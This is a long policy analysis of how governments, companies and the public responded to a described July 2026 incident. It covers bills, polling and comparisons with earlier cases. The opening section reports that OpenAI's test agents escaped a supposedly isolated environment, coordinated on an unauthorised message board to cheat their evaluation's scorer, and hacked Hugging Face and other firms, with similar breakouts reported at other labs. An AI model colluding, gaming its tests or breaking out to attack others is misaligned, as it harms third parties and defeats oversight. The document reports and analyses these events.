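In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers. Unlike with COVID-19, the cause was clear within days and nobody died. The months that followed therefore show how governments and companies respond to a warning, but not how they would respond to a disaster.

### The incident

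OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran many copies as agents, which act by themselves, in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet, and it had switched off some of their usual safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated a hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to a summary of the report by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13 to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. In its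 own technical report, OpenAI called the models' actions unintended.

The agents also got into other companies' systems, but the damage was apparently limited, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*. Similar incidents occurred at other AI companies. Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had hacked three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, the earliest in April. Meta reported a similar case in early August. METR had already documented dozens of lesser incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had also missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

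The attack was easy to attribute mainly because OpenAI admitted its role. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous attack, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. If OpenAI had kept quiet, people might have argued for months about whose agents had carried out the attack, much as Donald Hobson imagined them arguing about a nuclear explosion. Some observers still played the incident down by pointing out that people had disabled some of the guardrails.

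### Bills and a petition in July

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, presented the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the bill as a response to the incident. The bill would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Another bill from the same month, the Frontier Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the government suspend the development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Both bills would let officials stop a particular system they judged dangerous without halting AI development in general.

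On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found that the leading developers were close to agreeing that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

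Four days before the employees' statement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had shared a letter in which more than 50 companies argued that models whose weights anyone can download were essential to American leadership in AI. The letter didn't call for all models to be open. Its signatories were worried about falling behind, whereas the employees feared moving too fast.

The federal government took a modest first step in early August, when it introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release. Six weeks later, eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported that the terms were still unclear and that people in the industry doubted the review would have much force.

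### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry on September 8. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at 10%. No other researcher resigned so publicly that week, but *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) mentions a second former Anthropic researcher who went public, and Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment research at Anthropic, gave a figure above 10%. Years before, Hubinger had been among the researchers who hoped a warning shot would change how AI companies behaved.

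On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his call to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He admitted that the attack was easy to dismiss because "no one was hurt", but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be able to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

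His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

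The other company heads replied quickly. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk agreed within hours. *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the idea in principle.

Amodei wanted a slowdown at most, though several news reports called this a demand for a pause. He had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Even wanting a slowdown was a remarkable change for him, because he had thought the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense. He argued that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about safety from them.

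Critics asked why anyone should trust the companies to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed the warning about commercial races but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the current race and preparing to sell shares to the public. President Trump was also suspicious, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

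### Resistance in Washington

Congress returned from its summer recess on September 14. The House had only four working days before its members left to campaign for the November 3 midterm elections.

A day after acknowledging that AI needed some regulation, Trump called the idea that it might destroy humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had just announced that he would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Xi had, however, warned in July that AI must not escape human control.

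Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the argument about rivals more directly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium was out of the question because "we will lose our edge to China". By this reasoning, as in Tan's model, a frightening incident does not justify stopping.

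In a letter obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger. They asked for a vote on their existing bill, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and he wanted to make sure it continued.

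Both parties were divided over how to respond. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI, but Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on September 15, and the Senate's second-ranking Republican did not expect a vote. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the six-week recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but Democrats disagreed about whether to demand a pause or stricter testing. Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the recess.

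On September 23, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders presented the most far-reaching proposal of the year, a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill comes closer to halting AI development than anything else in Congress, although it would not bind other countries. The heads of technology companies also urged the United Nations to act that week, but nothing binding seems to have come of their appeals.

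### A hotline and an accord

Xi made a state visit to the United States in September, and the two governments took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline resembles the convention on reporting nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl. There was little sign of further cooperation. On October 2, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for joint work despite the progress at the summit.

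Trump responded to the companies on September 29, when he met technology executives at the White House. He and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it some.

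That day he also signed an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred name for AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This seems fair, but the accord did give the companies' promises some official backing. Two weeks earlier, Trump had been calling the subject a hoax.

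### Courts and states

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Whatever its merits, the suit gives companies another reason to be careful about slowing down together. Even if they trusted one another, they might need the government's permission to agree on a pace.

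California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state argues that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit is the legal step most directly connected to the incident. A victory could make careless testing expensive for every developer, but it would take time and would not limit how capable models may be.

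States have also passed binding laws on the most advanced models. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, a small sum for companies with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed a law in July that will require yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). These laws are ordinary regulation and do not restrict the pace of development. The Frontier Act would also block state laws on AI development for three years, so a federal response could weaken existing state rules.

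New York went further on data centres. By the end of July its governor, Kathy Hochul, had ordered a one-year moratorium on large new ones. That could slightly slow the growth of computing power, but residents had mainly complained about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water. On July 18, three days before OpenAI's disclosure, a conservative group coordinated 142 protests in 42 states against data centres.

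### Whether any company slowed down

The clearest change at the companies was that they let outside evaluators watch them. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four outside groups (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Both companies can remove some confidential information from what the evaluators publish. The evaluators could help verify a slowdown if the companies agreed on one, but their presence does not cause one.

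There is no clear sign that AI development slowed after the July incident. In July OpenAI had an unreleased model called Astra, and by November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was using GPT-6.2 Astra to control a simulated robot. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 that month. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), partly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one company. But release dates are a poor measure of pace, since companies often finish a model months before they release it. Companies might also have moved faster without the incident.

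In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a general pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first.

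Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence while trying to set a good example, and that this encouraged its rivals to do both. The criticism is hard to answer while Anthropic keeps building stronger models. In defence, Amodei argues that a leading company has more influence over the others, and he says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

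### What existed before July

Much of the response used proposals, organisations or grievances that were older than the incident.

| Step in 2026 | Kind of step | What existed before July |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Unclear; the sponsors presented it two days after the disclosure |
| Frontier Act | Bill | Attempts in 2025 to block state AI laws |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme | Bill | The bill itself, from 2025 |
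| Ban on superintelligence | Bill | Years of campaigning and a draft treaty from 2025 |
| Pre-release security review | Voluntary programme | Government work on monitoring new models |
| Embedded evaluators | Company commitment | METR, and a similar practice in banking |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Companies' own safety policies |
| State safety laws | Binding | The California and New York laws |
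| New York data-centre moratorium | Binding | Local opposition to data centres |

The binding steps had the weakest connection to the break-in. California and New York had passed their safety laws in 2025. The incident probably did not produce the Illinois law either, since legislatures usually pass bills some weeks before a governor signs them, but that case is less certain. In Washington, the incident and the September warnings mostly revived bills that lawmakers already had, which fits Kingdon's account.

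It also fits the earlier argument by the founder of PauseAI US that a warning shot works on people who already know what such an event would mean. Many AI researchers had said for years that models might cheat, cooperate with one another and escape their developers' control. Amodei and Altman, who had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, could treat a nearly harmless hack as evidence of something much worse, while Johnson thought the fears of extinction were overstated.

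### Why the alarm came in September

The political alarm came about two months after the attack, a delay that needs explaining if the attack caused the alarm. The incident may have mattered much less if the warnings from Coxon and Amodei caused the alarm instead.

Journalists mostly credited the warnings for the political response. eNCA wrote that Coxon had set off the alarm. BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) suggested that familiar fears became urgent because researchers had attached a date and a probability to them. Solender counted several new bipartisan efforts in the week after the employees spoke out. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, the insiders acted as stations that amplified concern about the risk, much as Kefauver's staff had with Frances Kelsey's story in 1962.

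But the gap was smaller than it looks. The public did not learn who was responsible until July 21, and by the end of that month there were two new bills, a statement from over a thousand employees and Altman's remark about slowing down. METR and OpenAI published their detailed reports on August 26, less than two weeks before Coxon resigned, and Amodei linked to METR's report in his essay. Congress was also away until September 14, which explains some of the delay.

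A third possibility is that the speed of AI progress mattered more than either the incident or the warnings. The employees' July statement does not mention the break-in. Its signatories were worried about companies automating AI research, which was also the first of Amodei's two reasons. Axios attributed the July mood to a summer of unsettling advances in AI capabilities. Amodei had been pressing for faster political action before the attack. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

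Most likely, insiders determined when the alarm came, and the incident made them more convincing. Lawmakers had heard predictions of extinction before, but this time they could point to something that had happened. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the attacks in their letter, as Amodei had in his essay. Nobody can say whether Coxon's resignation would have had the same effect without the incident, because both happened while AI was improving unusually fast.

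### Failure, or an unfinished response

One reading of these months is that concern is not enough. Congress passed no limit on AI development before the midterms, although the cause was clear, lawmakers had bills ready, and the heads of four leading AI companies supported a slowdown. In late November Amodei was still outlining what a law might contain. In Kingdon's terms, there was a recognised problem and there were workable proposals, but the politics were unfavourable. The few powerful people who blocked action feared China more than AI. Widespread elite concern achieved little because the president and the Speaker did not share it.

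The episode is good evidence that concern and a warning are not enough to bring about a halt. It does not show that governments would refuse one after a disaster, since the break-in harmed only companies and their data. It is also a weak test of whether Washington would agree to a halt that the industry wanted, because the company heads never asked for one.

Alternatively, five months may be too short to judge the response. Congress took about 17 months to act after the Exxon Valdez spill, and new federal rules on virus research came more than four years after COVID-19 began. In early December, both lawsuits and the legal status of the accord were still undecided. Lieu has proposed a special committee on AI if Democrats win control of the House. DeLeo and colleagues reported that experience can also accumulate over several events. If that happens here, the July 2026 break-in may matter mainly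 for how people interpret the next incident.

Supporters of this view can explain any delay by saying that the response needs more time, so the view needs a test. Holding a floor vote on one of the existing bills, making the accord legally binding, or talking with China about pace as well as incidents would count in its favour. If none of these happens during 2027, it will be hard to argue that the political response to the July incident is only delayed. There may be less time than that, because Amodei estimated that agents might be able to take over the internet between March and September 2027, sooner than Congress would act if it took as long as it did over oil spills.

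## Public and official concern about AI before and after July 2026

Most Americans were already uneasy about AI when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident can therefore help show whether a nearly harmless warning increases concern among an already worried public, and whether that concern gives politicians a reason to act, but not how a country without prior concern would respond.

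### Concern before the incident

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. For the latest figures, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, just over a week before the agents began organising their attack.

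No AI disaster happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The most likely cause of the jump in concern is ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and let millions of people try the technology themselves. Public concern can therefore grow without an accident, as concern among biologists did before they paused gene splicing in 1974.

Other surveys have also found that more people are negative than positive about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly recruited people, and all five found this. Roser left out polls of people who sign up to take surveys, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked the same question. The polling company YouGov also relies on volunteers, so its results are better evidence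 of how opinion has changed than of exactly how many people hold a view.

### What changed after July

In March 2026, 55% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% gave that answer when the question was repeated in September, after people had heard about the break-in and the warnings from Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei. This measure rose quickly before the incident but did not rise after it, and the 2-point fall could easily be chance.

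But the question is a poor test of what the incident might have changed. An attack on a software company gives most people little reason to expect harm in their daily lives, though it could make them more afraid that humans will lose control of AI. There is some evidence that this fear has grown, mostly on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose by 19 points between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed.

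| Question | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? Liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| The same question, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| What is the country's most important problem? Share naming technology (Gallup) | 1% at most (April to July 2026) | 1% at most (August and September 2026) |

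Concern about extinction fell and then rose again over those three years. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a figure of 36% from a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults with nearly the same wording. YouGov reported in June 2025 that concern was rising again, so some of the increase among liberals probably came before July 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken from September 18 to 21, soon after the warnings from inside the companies, which may have had more effect than the break-in itself.

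*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes another large autumn poll, for which the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In May, 71% had called the pace too fast in a different poll, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). These results don't show whether concern changed between May and September, because the two pollsters used different questions and recruited people differently.

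Many more Americans support slowing AI development than stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options that month, 47% wanted American companies to slow their development of powerful AI systems, and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

Poll answers might change if people had to assume that China would keep developing AI, just as American support for stopping nuclear tests depended on whether the Soviet Union would stop. In *Fox News Poll*, Balara (2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI in December 2025, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. This suggests that a smaller share of voters than of politicians accept the argument about competing with rivals. However,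 hardly anyone objects to being careful, and a voter could choose that answer without accepting that the United States should slow down alone.

### Concern without salience

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken just before the incident. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't list AI, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction therefore listed AI, hardly more than the 6% of voters in general.

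Some of those people may not have meant their answer very seriously, and others may feel helpless. The Associated Press interviewed a Minnesota truck driver about its autumn poll. He mentioned the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

AI remained a low priority for voters after July. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues, although half said it was moving too fast. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, so it is unlikely to have played down voters' interest in AI.

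Gallup (2026) asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In its monthly results table, *Most Important Problem*, the share who named the advancement of computers and technology never exceeded 1% between April and September. The July interviews ended on the 19th, two days before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. The table has no separate category for AI, and someone worried about losing work to AI might have answered "unemployment", so the results may understate concern about AI.

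Governments can act on a problem that few people name as a concern, as they did with nuclear testing, but Kennedy and Khrushchev had other reasons to want a test ban treaty. An American president who does not want to slow AI development currently has little reason to fear losing votes over that position.

In the midterm elections on November 3, about 4 in 10 voters considered the economy the most important issue and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

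Data centres mattered more to voters than AI had in the September ranking. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one, and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, which CBS News says helped the party. Many would have done so anyway, and most Republican voters also opposed a local data centre but still voted mainly for their own party. The exit polls therefore don't show how many votes the issue changed.

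### What people are afraid of

An AI data centre is a large building that raises local electricity demand, and a town can refuse to have one. Losing control of AI is harder to picture and harder for a local politician to act on. Concerns about data centres, loss of control, jobs and children also call for different laws.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that worry about job losses was growing and that young adults in particular had become more concerned about AI. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed a data centre in their community, and Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that opponents mostly cited electricity costs and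 water use. YouGov found that 79% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on children's development, but the survey asked about technology in general, not AI specifically.

| Worry | Survey result | Policy that most directly addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts on its own to harm humanity | 33% worry more about this than about misuse | Safety tests, a slowdown or a halt |
| People use AI to harm humanity | 52% worry more about this than about AI acting alone | Limits on who can use powerful models; better security |
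| Jobs | 70% expect fewer opportunities | Retraining, taxes, protection for workers |
| Data centres | 65% oppose one nearby | Local bans; rules on electricity prices |
| Children | 79% worry about technology's effects on them | Age limits and rules on products |

The percentages come from different questions, so we can't use them to rank the worries, except for the first two, which Quinnipiac asked people to compare in September. Even after a break-in by AI agents acting without instructions, more people chose human misuse as their greater concern. That would matter after an AI disaster, because people who mainly fear criminals or foreign governments may want their own country to have stronger AI.

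Fear of extinction is also common, although the figures vary with the wording of the question. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports a lower figure from another poll. Both are far above the 27% who thought extinction likely in Jain's poll, because people can worry about something they consider unlikely.

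People with these worries can still support the same policy. A law that slowed AI development might protect some jobs for a while and reduce demand for data centres. But politicians can also satisfy each group separately. New York's moratorium on large data centres did little about the danger of losing control of AI, and a government that paid displaced workers could let the AI race continue.

### Parties, officials and experts

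Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In June 2026, before the incident, the figures were 49% and 56%. In AP-NORC's autumn poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. Pew and AP-NORC asked different questions, so their results cannot show whether the gap widened after July.

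Attitudes to President Trump may explain part of the gap in concern between the parties. The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had some trust in the United States to regulate AI. If Democrats worry more because they distrust the people in charge, the parties could swap positions again under a Democratic president. COVID-19 showed that partisan suspicion can delay rules that both sides might once have accepted.

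Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, while 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so the companies' warnings may have had more effect on legislators than on the public.

Evidence of officials' concern comes mostly from their public statements, which overstate concern if worried legislators speak up and the rest keep quiet. In September the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules to prevent grave harm. Republicans were divided, and Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a slowdown because of China. Slightly fewer than half of adults told AP-NORC that competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy, so the two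 most powerful Republicans gave it more weight than most of the public did.

Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public but also take its dangers seriously. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web, 56% of AI experts expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet Roussel and colleagues based their 15% chance of catastrophe on surveys of AI researchers. Someone can expect AI to turn out well and still think there is a substantial chance of disaster. Employees chose whether to sign the July statement on pacing AI development, so the number who signed is weak evidence of how common their view is inside the companies.

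### Britain, the European Union and China

British opinion before the incident was similar to American opinion. YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. In May 2026, 7 in 10 people were worried about AI's economic effects and 1 in 5 thought it would cause civil unrest, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). The title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* indicates that concern rose further in September.

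AI was not among Britain's leading political issues either. In June the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that people most often named the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%) as important issues. Asked how AI might harm them, 81% said it would make fake news harder to recognise and 77% mentioned the use of their data without consent, both problems that call for ordinary regulation.

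Concern about AI is lower in many other countries than in the United States. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) compares the United States with 24 other countries, including several in the European Union. International surveys have generally found people in China much more optimistic about AI than Americans are.

The views of China's leaders probably matter more than those of its public, as they seem to have done when China slowed its nuclear expansion after Fukushima. Xi Jinping's July warning about losing control of AI suggests some concern among the leadership, but a public warning is weak evidence that he would accept slower AI development.

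## What the cases show when compared

Comparing the July 2026 break-in with earlier cases gives a rough test of how much existing public concern affects the political response. Outcomes in the table refer to the activity involved in each case, so a halt in the Fukushima rows means stopping reactors. The ratings are judgements, and someone who knew the cases well could reasonably change several.

| Case | Public concern before | Elite concern before | Ready policy | Clear cause | Rivalry | Outcome |
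|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir deaths, 1937 | Some | Some | Yes | Yes | Low | Regulation |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Low | Low | No | Yes | High | Little change |
| Sputnik, 1957 | High, about the Soviet Union | High, about the Soviet Union | Partly | Yes | High | Acceleration |
| Thalidomide, United States, 1962 | Low about safety | Some | Yes | Yes | Low | Regulation |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Some, about fallout | High | Yes | Yes | High | Halt to atmospheric tests only |
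| Gene splicing, 1974 | Low | High among scientists | No | No accident | Some | Brief, partial halt |
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Some | Some | Unclear | Yes | Low | Regulation |
| Three Mile Island, Sweden, 1979 | High | Some | No | Yes | Low | Promised halt, later withdrawn |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Some | High | Yes | Probable | Low | Cuts, then a near-total halt |
| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | High | Some | Partly | Yes | Low on safety | Regulation |
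| September 11, 2001 | Some | Some | Yes | Yes | Low | Regulation |
| Fukushima, Germany, 2011 | High | Some | Yes | Yes | Low | Halt |
| Fukushima, France, 2011 | High | Low | No | Yes | Low | Little change |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | High | Low | No | Yes | Low | Halt, partly reversed |
| Fukushima, China, 2011 | Low | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Low | Slowdown |
| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | Low | Some | Partly | Yes | Low | Temporary, partial halt |
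| COVID-19: virus research | Low | Some | Partly | Disputed | Some | Little change until 2024; funding ban in 2026 |
| COVID-19: lockdowns | Low | Some | Partly | Yes | Low | Temporary halt to much of daily life |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | High, with low salience | High | Yes | Yes | High | Little change so far |

Excluding the recent ban on funding virus research, seven rows include a halt that lasted months or longer. In five of them, the public or elites were very worried beforehand. In the sixth, the 2014 funding pause, a group of scientists had already been campaigning against the research. The seventh, the lockdowns, was the only one with little prior concern outside specialist circles. Five other rows had high concern but no such halt, so high concern did not guarantee one.

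The halts that lasted were also the ones for which governments already had a worked-out measure: the end of atmospheric nuclear testing, the restrictions on CFCs and the closure of German reactors. The pause in gene splicing, the shutdown of Japan's reactors, the 2014 funding pause and the lockdowns all began without a complete policy, and all ended or partly ended within a few years.

### Testing the four positions

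The position that prior concern weakens a response fits the cases least well. By 2011, Germans had heard warnings about nuclear power for more than 35 years, and their government reacted to Fukushima by permanently closing the country's reactors. Three Mile Island fits this position better, because the nuclear industry's defenders had organised too.

Thalidomide shows that a disaster can create concern that did not exist before, but political responses don't seem to depend mostly on the amount of harm. The strongest evidence is COVID-19, which led to limits on virus research far more slowly than the harmless laboratory accidents of 2014 did. The dispute over where the virus came from explains part of the difference. Uncertainty about the cause can't explain the response to Castle Bravo, though, because its cause was obvious and most Americans favoured more tests afterwards.

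France is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that prior concern changes the size or direction of a response. Opposition to new reactors was similar in France and Germany, yet France did much less. The view still holds if concern includes the worries of parties and officials, which were much weaker in France. The response to Sputnik supports the claim about direction, since Americans who feared the Soviet Union wanted to go faster.

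No technology in the table is a clear counterexample to the claim that a halt requires prior concern. China comes closest, but it only slowed its nuclear expansion after Fukushima, and its officials may already have had their own concerns. The lockdowns are the strongest evidence against the claim, although they stopped ordinary life rather than a technology.

### September 11 and the lockdowns

Few people were thinking about a pandemic in late 2019, and few Americans were thinking about terrorism in the summer of 2001. A fair number of Americans said terrorism worried them when pollsters asked about it directly, but hardly any named it as the country's most important problem until the attacks. Governments still responded on an enormous scale both times, partly by carrying out plans they already had and partly by reacting to immediate danger.

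On the morning of September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. It had never done this in an emergency, and no campaign had asked for it. Airlines began flying again two days later. The measures that lasted drew on earlier work. President Bush could sign the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks because so much of it already existed. Early in 2001, a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman had proposed an agency much like the Department of Homeland Security.

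Existing plans had less influence on lockdowns. China sealed off the city of Wuhan in January 2020, and by April governments had asked or ordered roughly half of the world's people to stay at home. Many countries had plans for an influenza pandemic, some of which covered closing schools, but few included confining a whole population. Governments acted mainly because hospitals in Wuhan and then northern Italy were overwhelmed and their own could be next. Many also copied neighbouring countries.

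Earlier experience did affect what kind of response countries chose. Taiwan had a SARS outbreak in 2003, and South Korea had a MERS outbreak in 2015. Both had prepared to test people and trace their contacts, and neither imposed a national lockdown in 2020.

During COVID-19, governments closed shops and schools within weeks, but the American government took years to tighten its rules on virus research. Lockdowns protected people from an infection they could catch that week, whereas stricter research rules were a precaution against a future pandemic that might never happen. An immediate danger seems to be enough for governments to stop an activity even when there was little concern beforehand, but only while the danger is obvious.

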